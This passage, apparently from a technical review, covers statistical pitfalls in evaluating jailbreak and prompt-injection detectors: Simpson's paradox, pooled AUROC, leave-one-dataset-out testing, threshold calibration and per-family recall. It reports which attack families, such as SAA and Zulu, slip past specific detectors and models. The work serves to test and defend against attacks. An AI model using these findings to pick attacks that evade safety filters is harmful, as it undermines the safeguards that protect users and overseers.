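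Direct standardisation corrects for a difference in mix. The evaluator declares a share π_k for each subgroup, with the shares adding up to 1, and calculates

R* = Σ π_k r_k

for every classifier. Applied to the first pair of guards, it puts A ahead under any mix, although the size of the recall varies a lot.

| Declared mix | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% direct requests, 20% jailbreaks | 86% | 80% |
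| 50% direct requests, 50% jailbreaks | 72.5% | 65% |
| 20% direct requests, 80% jailbreaks | 59% | 50% |

For the kidney stones, *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights each treatment's success rates by how common each stone size was among all 700 patients. This gives about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other procedure, almost exactly swapping the original figures.

When neither side wins in every group, the result can depend on the declared mix. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* analyzes data from the six largest graduate departments at Berkeley, which admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants changes the rates to 39% for men and 43% for women. But two of the six departments admitted men at a slightly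 higher rate than women, and a mix of only those two would put men ahead. An evaluator who chooses the mix after seeing the results can therefore sometimes determine which side wins.

Precision shouldn't be standardised by averaging subgroup precisions, because they depend on how much each guard flags. A better method is to standardise recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) separately, declare the share p of prompts that are harmful, and calculate

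precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

With equal weights for the two subgroups and p = 0.01, guard C's precision is 0.6% and guard D's is 4.9%.

Standardisation corrects only for differences in the mix. It assumes that recall on guard B's 200 jailbreaks is a fair estimate of its recall on guard A's 800, which would be wrong if B's were older and better known. It also can't estimate a guard's recall on a subgroup it was never tested on. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a related limit when language models grade AI agents. The graders' errors distorted comparisons between agents by 4.3 points on average and by up to 13.1. The part explained by task mix averaged 4.6 points in absolute size and the part specific to the agents averaged 4.0, so correcting for task mix would have left a substantial error.

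### When the split is misleading

Pearl argues that the numbers alone can't show whether pooled or subgroup figures are more trustworthy, though the examples so far might suggest that subgroup figures always are. In his example, 20 of 40 patients who took a drug recovered (50%), compared with 16 of 40 who didn't take it (40%). But when the patients were split into two groups, the recovery rate in each was lower with the drug than without it, at 60% versus 70% in one group and 20% versus 30% in the other.

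If the groups are men and women, the separate figures are right and the drug is harmful. The combined figures make it look helpful because men were more likely to take it and recovered more often anyway. Now suppose the counts are the same, but the groups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect, so the combined figures are right and the drug helps.

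Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a split gives the causal effect if the treatment doesn't affect the variable used for the split and that variable accounts for every other route by which treatment and outcome could be associated. The effect can then be calculated by direct standardisation, weighting each subgroup's result by its share of the population. Pearl also proves that an action which raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes.

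A safety classifier can break that condition if it assigns prompts to subgroups itself. Suppose guards A and B from the table received the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and each sorted them into direct requests and jailbreaks. Guard A put 200 in the direct group and 800 in the jailbreak group, while guard B put 800 in the direct group and 200 in the jailbreak group. Every count in the table stays the same, but B now has the better recall because it catches 800 of the shared prompts and A catches only 590. The split is misleading because "jailbreak" refers to different prompts in each column. The proof for shared test sets relies on each prompt belonging to the same subgroup whichever guard is being tested.

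Evaluators can avoid this by labelling the subgroups before any classifier runs. They should not compare guards within categories that the guards assign themselves, such as topic, confidence level or whether a prompt was escalated. Live traffic is harder because a guard can change what people send. A user whose direct request is blocked may rewrite it as a jailbreak, so a guard that catches more direct requests may face more jailbreaks. Evaluators can address this by assigning users to guards at random and measuring how many users eventually obtain harmful content. They can still break down the results by each user's first request, since the guard had not yet influenced it.

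Pearl considers the paradox resolved. Fenton and colleagues disagree, because an unrecorded variable could always reverse the result again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pearl's explanation as a topic of continued debate. The objection is serious for comparisons based on live traffic, where nobody can list everything that influenced which guard received which prompt. It is much weaker for recall on a shared test set with labels fixed in advance.

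### Reported cases in AI safety

No one appears to have documented Simpson's paradox in a comparison of guard models. This is unsurprising, since each paper usually tests all its guards on the same benchmarks and averages the scores with the same weights. Reversals between papers would also be hard to spot without the counts for each subgroup.

The nearest case in alignment research comes from *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, in which Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias and then tested them for other biases. They say their findings align with Simpson's paradox. On questions about physical appearance, Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and rose from 68.0% to 88.2% on the rest. The overall gain hides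 the drop on ambiguous questions, but it isn't a reversal, which would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while rising overall. That is impossible if the model answers the same questions before and after training.

Another model in the study, Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 1,471 of 1,576 questions about physical appearance before training and to 1,575 afterwards. Accuracy over valid answers rose by 6.5 points, from 68.7% to 75.1%. If invalid answers count as wrong, the rise is about 11 points. The change in denominator didn't reverse the comparison here, but it hid over a third of the improvement.

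*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses overall and in every hazard category except sexual content, where it fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. This isn't Simpson's paradox either, because the other categories moved in the same direction as the total.

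## Ranking scores that reward recognising the dataset

When a test set merges several datasets, most pairs that AUROC compares contain prompts from different datasets. A classifier can rank these pairs correctly by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. It can therefore have a high pooled AUROC even if it can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones within any single dataset.

### AUROC as a sum over pairs of datasets

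Let a_j be the share of all harmful prompts that come from dataset j, and b_k the share of all harmless prompts that come from dataset k. Let A_jk be the AUROC computed with only the harmful prompts from j and the harmless prompts from k. Then

AUROC = Σ_j Σ_k a_j b_k A_jk

Kallus and Zhou (2019) state this identity for groups of people in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Only the terms with j = k compare prompts from the same source, and their total weight is Σ a_k b_k.

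Suppose two datasets contain 100 prompts each, with 90 harmful prompts in dataset 1 and 10 in dataset 2. A classifier scores every prompt in dataset 1 at 0.9 and every prompt in dataset 2 at 0.1, regardless of content.

| Harmful prompt from | Harmless prompt from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 1 | 900 | 450 |
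| Dataset 2 | Dataset 2 | 900 | 450 |
| Dataset 2 | Dataset 1 | 100 | 0 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each dataset it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

Pooling can also make a classifier look worse. Suppose each of two datasets has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. In dataset 1, the harmless prompts score 0.1 and the harmful ones 0.3. In dataset 2, the harmless prompts score 0.6 and the harmful ones 0.8. The classifier separates the classes perfectly within each dataset, but every harmful prompt from dataset 1 ranks below every harmless prompt from dataset 2. These make up a quarter of all harmful-harmless pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

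Given the dataset sizes and class shares in Fomin's collection, only about 2% of harmful-benign prompt pairs come from the same dataset. A score that ranked prompts only by their source dataset's share of harmful prompts would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.97.

Medical researchers have measured this effect on real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system.

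Zech and colleagues also varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. A network trained with pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other did better than a network trained on equal rates on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from the third hospital.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often test classifiers by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they randomly split the prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. If the prompts come from several datasets, each part contains some from all of them, so the classifier is always trained on prompts from every dataset it is tested on.

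Fomin also compared cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which tests each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the end of the user's message. Its pooled AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. The gap was about as large or larger on three other models.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Gap (points) |
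|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An ordinary held-out test set did not reveal the problem. Six of the datasets have official test splits, and the Llama probe scored 0.997 on these because it had trained on other prompts from the same six sources. The next table gives its accuracy on those splits, where they exist, and under LODO.

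| Dataset | Content | Harmful | Official test split | LODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool responses | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | – | 42.8% |
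| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, political bias | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | Emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
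| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 0% | – | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |

The probe's false-positive rate is 17.4% on Enron emails and 0.4% on Dolly. The largest drop from the official test split is 25.4 points, on Jayavibhav. Half of that dataset is harmful, so the probe can't have done well on the official split just by recognising the dataset. It must also have learned differences between harmful and harmless prompts that hold in Jayavibhav but not elsewhere. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points between cross-validation and LODO accuracy on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole problem.

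Results for individual datasets also depend heavily on the underlying model and on the token position where the probe reads it. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all of InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. Reading Llama at the last token before its answer, rather than at the end of the user's message, raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%.

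### What the LODO figure still pools

LODO changes what the classifier trains on, but not which pairs the pooled AUROC counts. In about 98% of the pairs behind the 0.912, the two prompts still come from different datasets. Only the six mixed datasets have an AUROC of their own, and under LODO it ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. BIPIA supplies 29% of the harmful prompts in the collection, but the 0.912 doesn't show how poorly the probe ranks them against BIPIA's own harmless prompts.

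The pooled LODO figure also combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which can bias it. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) explain this bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Suppose a classifier learns nothing and scores every prompt by the share of harmful prompts in its training set. Leaving out harmful prompts lowers that share, so those prompts get low scores, and leaving out harmless prompts does the opposite. Real classifiers' scores also tend partly toward the average of their training data. On random labels, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, Austin and colleagues left out one item at a time and got a mean of 0.23 for logistic regression.

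In Fomin's collection, leaving out Mosscap lowers the harmful share of the training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly raises it to 52%. These shifts would make the LODO figure too low and the gap too wide. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should offset much of this bias, but the 17 classifiers' scores may still be on different scales.

Other features of the collection make LODO too easy. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so a classifier tested on one has still trained on the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The audit for duplicates found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one of these datasets is left out, the copies stay in the training data.

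LODO requires retraining the classifier once for each dataset, which outsiders usually can't do with a released product. They can instead check whether its training data overlaps with the benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this by comparing a released injection detector's published training data with the benchmark used to promote it. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses LODO alongside other checks, including a control with random labels and a search for near-duplicates between sources.

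### How much of the gap shortcuts explain

Fomin tested directly whether a prompt's source dataset can be identified from a model's activations. A classifier trained on Llama's last-layer activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

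A probe could have this information available without using it. To look for features that a probe does use and that depend on particular datasets, Fomin defined the retention of feature j as

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on everything and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. A retention near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. One feature that was much more active on harmful prompts kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

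With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The share depends a lot on the cutoff, and on Llama it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. None of the seven attempted repairs closed the gap.

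| Repair | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
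| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second repair raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify the dataset partly overlap with those that identify harm. Some overlap is expected in this collection because the source determines the label in every single-class dataset.

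### Trigger words and sentence patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied what probes learn instead of harm. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and each correctly labelled more than 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets. They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequency of words and short word sequences (n-grams) in each class. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. So a classifier can score highly on such a test without understanding what a prompt asks for.

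On datasets that were not in their training data, the probes caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe did much better on AdvBench, but it was trained on many more datasets, including HarmBench.

Wang, Wei and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to change the sentence pattern, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in the XSTest benchmark. These questions use alarming words in harmless ways, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

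The weakness seems to come from how the probes were trained rather than from the underlying models. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the same kinds of model answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets.

A probe can also improve without relying on words about attacks. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to each prompt before reading the activations. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised LODO AUROC by up to about 4 points, and asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about equally well for ranking. They don't claim that the probe detects harm itself or that the method closes the LODO gap.

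### Comparing prompts from the same source

Medical statisticians use a covariate-adjusted ROC curve to remove the part of a test's apparent accuracy that comes from a known characteristic of the patients. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) uses the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with the disease tend to be older, and PSA tends to rise with age, so the pooled curve partly measures how well age predicts cancer. The adjusted curve compares men of the same age.

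For prompts, the covariate can be the source dataset. For each dataset k, the evaluator finds the threshold that flags a share t of its harmless prompts and measures recall on its harmful prompts, ROC_k(t). The adjusted curve is the average of these recalls, weighted by each dataset's share of the harmful prompts:

AROC(t) = Σ_k a_k ROC_k(t)

The area under this curve is Σ a_k A_kk, a weighted average of the datasets' individual AUROCs. An equivalent method is to replace each score with its percentile among the scores of harmless prompts from the same dataset, and then draw an ordinary ROC curve.

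Adjusting for the dataset lowers the area from 0.90 to 0.50 in the example where scores reveal only the dataset, and raises it from 0.75 to 1.00 in the example with shifted scales. Janes and Pepe describe the same two errors in medicine. Pooling patients of different ages makes PSA look better at detecting prostate cancer than it is, because age is related to the disease. Pooling ratings from different radiologists makes them look less accurate than they are when they use the same rating scale differently.

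*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) points out that the pooled ROC curve isn't an average of the curves for each group. Pooling applies one threshold to everyone, so the groups can have different false-positive rates at each point on the curve. *ROCnReg* (2020), an R package, estimates the pooled, group-specific and covariate-adjusted curves.

The adjustment needs harmless prompts from every source. In Fomin's collection, it would cover only the six mixed datasets, which contain 53% of the harmful prompts, and BIPIA would have over half the weight. The adjusted curve also assumes a separate threshold for each dataset. A filter that applies one threshold to all traffic would do badly in the example with shifted scales despite its perfect adjusted score, so the pooled score of 0.75 is more useful for judging such a filter.

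### Comparing prompts across sources

Kallus and Zhou propose reporting the terms A_jk for different groups, which they call cross-group AUC, or xAUC. They trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to give higher scores to defendants who were less likely to reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests it worked slightly better for Black defendants. But a Black defendant who didn't reoffend ranked above a white defendant who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time. With the groups reversed, the figure was 81.3%.

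For a safety classifier, the xAUCs form a table with one row for each source of harmful prompts and one column for each source of harmless prompts. The table for Fomin's collection would have 12 rows and 11 columns, and only six of its 132 cells would compare prompts from the same dataset. The table can include single-class datasets, and it shows which harmless prompts a classifier confuses with which attacks. A high value still needs interpretation, since a classifier may rank AdvBench requests above Enron emails only because it can tell short requests from emails. Comparing AdvBench with Dolly's short instructions is more informative.

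David and Fomin use a simpler version that compares each harmful dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts. This gives an AUROC for all nine of their datasets that contain harmful prompts, whereas an AUROC can be computed within only four of them. It also exposed a failure that was not visible in the mean. On Llama, appending an instruction to read the message carefully lowered the mean by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the score on Mosscap from 83 to 63 and raised the scores on Deepset and HarmBench.

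### Harmless twins

Adjusting for the dataset doesn't help when harmful and harmless examples from the same dataset differ in some other obvious way. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes for detecting injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working with email, banking and other applications. In the usual evaluation, harmful examples are moments just after an agent reads an injection, and harmless examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. A baseline that saw only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

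The remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless example taken from the same point in the same task, without the injection. With these paired examples as the negatives, the probes' median AUROC across six models fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the paired examples and 98% of harmless notices formatted like the injections.

Kale and Vishwanath then added such twins and notices to the training data. In applications the probes had trained on, median AUROC against the twins rose to 0.98, and the share of twins flagged fell to 17%. In new applications, the retrained probes also ranked plain-text attacks above their twins more reliably than the standard probes did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. But their scores there were lower overall, so at the default threshold they caught only 58% of those attacks, compared with 95% for the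 standard probes.

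## One threshold applied to many kinds of traffic

Developers often set a threshold to meet a false-positive budget, the share of harmless prompts that the classifier may flag, using a calibration set of harmless prompts. If s(x) is the score of prompt x, C the calibration set and α the budget, the threshold is

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C

With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, τ is the score that 50 of the prompts exceed. The calculation uses no attack prompts, so it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

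The budget covers the calibration set as a whole, not each kind of prompt in it. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 900 everyday requests and 100 questions about computer security, and that 20 of the everyday requests and 30 of the security questions score above the threshold. The false-positive rate is 5% overall, but 2.2% on everyday requests and 30% on security questions. In general, if subgroup k makes up a share b_k of the harmless prompts, and a fraction f_k(τ) of that subgroup scores above τ, then

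α = Σ b_k f_k(τ)

Calibration sets the overall false positive rate but not the rate for each kind of traffic, and the overall rate changes with the mix of traffic. If half the traffic were security questions, the same threshold would flag 16% of harmless prompts. Recall also varies between attack families because each has its own spread of scores, so τ catches a different share of each.

Even with an unchanged mix, the quantile rule often misses its budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, applied it to 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% budget, and the true false-positive rate stayed within the budget only about half the time. They propose a higher threshold. If τ is the k-th lowest of n harmless scores, the probability that the true rate exceeds α is at most

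Σ_{j=k}^{n} (n choose j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j)

and the developer takes the smallest k that brings this below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, only 4 prompts may then score above the threshold, instead of 10.

This guarantee requires a minimum number of harmless prompts. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold at the highest calibration score doesn't meet the guarantee, no lower threshold will. At the highest score the bound is (1 − α)^n, so with a tolerance of 5%, a developer needs 59 harmless prompts for a 5% budget, 299 for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget. A developer who wants the guarantee for every subgroup needs that many prompts from each.

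### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt keeps its budget on another. They used four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
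- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- The fourth is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The evaluation also included a baseline that uses only the text and measures its perplexity, or how improbable it is under a language model. Each detector was tested on four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) against twelve attack families, with budgets of 1% and 5%.

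They first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which real users had typed into an online demo.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
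| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Most of the results are above the roughly 9% rate that chance alone could produce with only 200 calibration prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat came closer to the budget, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap. For MTK and the linear probe, the gap is partly because Dolly also supplied some of their harmless reference prompts, so new Dolly prompts get low scores and pull the threshold down.

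*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, also set thresholds on Dolly for one test, then applied them to harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. The false-positive rate of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, rose from 4% to 55%. MTK's fell from 5% to 2%, though its reference bank contained 200 prompts from the same benchmark.

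Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set the thresholds of eight such detectors to allow 5% false positives, then found rates between 3.87% and 30.20% on another benchmark. A threshold's false-positive rate can also drift over time. In a 14-month test of a malware classifier, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed these increases.

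### Recall by attack family at a fixed budget

A threshold set on real-user prompts brings the false-positive rate back within budget but lowers recall. For MTK on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that mean recall over the twelve families fell from 0.965 with the Dolly threshold to 0.570 with a ToxicChat threshold. The loss varied widely across families. The table gives MTK's AUROC and its recall at the 5% budget for five of them.

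| Model | SAA | Zulu | AutoDAN | DrAttack | PAIR | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 / 0.114 | 0.902 / 0.034 | 0.969 / 0.936 | 0.922 / 0.584 | 0.936 / 0.768 | 0.935 / 0.570 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 / 0.002 | 0.975 / 0.752 | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.960 / 0.862 | 0.956 / 0.828 | 0.962 / 0.742 |
| Mistral | 0.981 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.688 | 0.925 / 0.108 | 0.928 / 0.124 | 0.977 / 0.906 | 0.943 / 0.608 |
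| Vicuna | 0.850 / 0.026 | 0.866 / 0.108 | 0.961 / 0.744 | 0.957 / 0.788 | 0.939 / 0.726 | 0.912 / 0.554 |

The recall of 0.002 for SAA on Llama-3 is the case described at the start, in which MTK caught one attack in 500. On Llama-2, AutoDAN and SAA differ by less than 0.03 in AUROC but by more than 0.8 in recall. The attack family that MTK detects poorly also varies by model. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only about a tenth of the AutoDAN prompts, while on both Llama models it caught almost all of the AutoDAN prompts.

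The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the detector might have failed because of that request rather than the attack. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests. Recall was again low, at 0.112 on Llama-2, 0.007 on Llama-3 and 0.018 on Vicuna. When they removed the attack-specific part of each prompt, recall rose to 0.935 on Llama-2 and 0.969 on Llama-3, which suggests that the attack caused the low recall on those two models. On Vicuna it rose only to 0.067, so MTK seems to miss those requests even without the attack.

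Other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and recall below 0.20. Without SAA, this is still true of 9 pairings, and the Zulu family accounts for 8 of those.

At a 1% budget, the highest mean recall of any internal detector was 0.416, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but its mean recall was 0.174.

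### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Low recall on a family can have two causes. One is a ranking failure, where the classifier doesn't score the family's prompts above harmless ones. On SAA, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 has an AUROC of 0.090, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the linear probe has 0.586. No reasonable threshold would help, so the scoring method itself has to improve.

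In an operating-point failure, the family's prompts score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few that determine the threshold. MTK's results for SAA on the two Llama models are an example. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a recall of about 0.72 at a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.918 to about 0.63. The actual recalls are far lower because the SAA prompts' scores cluster together, mostly just below the threshold.

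Tightly grouped scores also make recall very sensitive to the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's recall on SAA rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. That increase is only 11 more flagged prompts (from 27 to 38) among the 500 harmless ones used to measure the rate. A threshold this close to the jump needs checking on more harmless prompts, even if a developer can tolerate 8% false alarms. The miss on SAA with Llama-3 is more stable, and small changes in the calibration sample don't fix it.

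Training can cause a similar instability. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written Kazakh, trained a classifier three times, changing only the random seed. At thresholds set for a 1% budget, recall ranged from 32.4% to 99.7% because many scores were bunched just below the maximum. Recall from a single run would have hidden this range.

In these cases, evaluators need a separate recall curve for each family near the intended operating point. *RankShift* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs, reports a simple version of such a curve. On one dataset, the method had an AUROC of 0.983 but detected 2.4% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm level, 21.3% at 5% and 52.7% at 10%.

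### Changing the reference data

A developer who finds that a detector misses one family can add examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts that resemble SAA but don't appear in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged the results over three reference banks. The table gives recall on SAA, followed by mean recall on the other eleven families.

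| Model | Original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.706 / 0.564 |
| Llama-3 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 1.000 / 0.727 |
| Mistral | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.324 / 0.095 |
| Vicuna | 0.011 / 0.563 | 0.009 / 0.559 | 1.000 / 0.492 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change fixed the low recall on SAA but lowered recall on the other families by six or seven points. On Mistral, it lowered recall on SAA and reduced it to nearly zero on the other families. The decline on Llama-2 is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because ordinary replacements lowered recall on the other families by about as much.

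On Llama-3, the average over the twelve families rises from 0.72 to 0.75 because the large gain on SAA outweighs the losses on other families. Reporting only the average would hide those losses, so a developer who repairs one family should retest all the others at the new threshold.

With the test prompts fixed, MTK's recall on SAA for Mistral also varied from 0 to 1 depending on which reference bank was randomly drawn. The perfect recall in the earlier table comes from the random seed set in the released code, and the median over 50 seeds was 0.303.

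### Limits of the study

The four chat models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are several generations old, and the detectors are research systems rather than a large developer's filters. The GradSafe results on models other than Llama-2 and all the HiddenDetect results come from adapted versions of those detectors. Some families are small. Tehabsim and colleagues say their results don't rank the detectors.

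Recall here is the share of attack prompts flagged, not the share of harm prevented. The team checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had labelled harmful, and only 3 contained harm that someone could act on.

The attacks were fixed, published prompts that nobody adapted to the detectors. An adaptive attacker could probably do better, so the recalls more likely overstate security than understate it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested attacks aimed at MTK, which caught 76% of the prompts from the attack its authors considered strongest on Llama-2. But that test used a threshold set on Dolly, and a Dolly threshold flagged 23.6% of real-user prompts in the later study. MTK's recall against the same attack is unknown at a threshold that flags 5% of real-user prompts.

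### Newer classifiers

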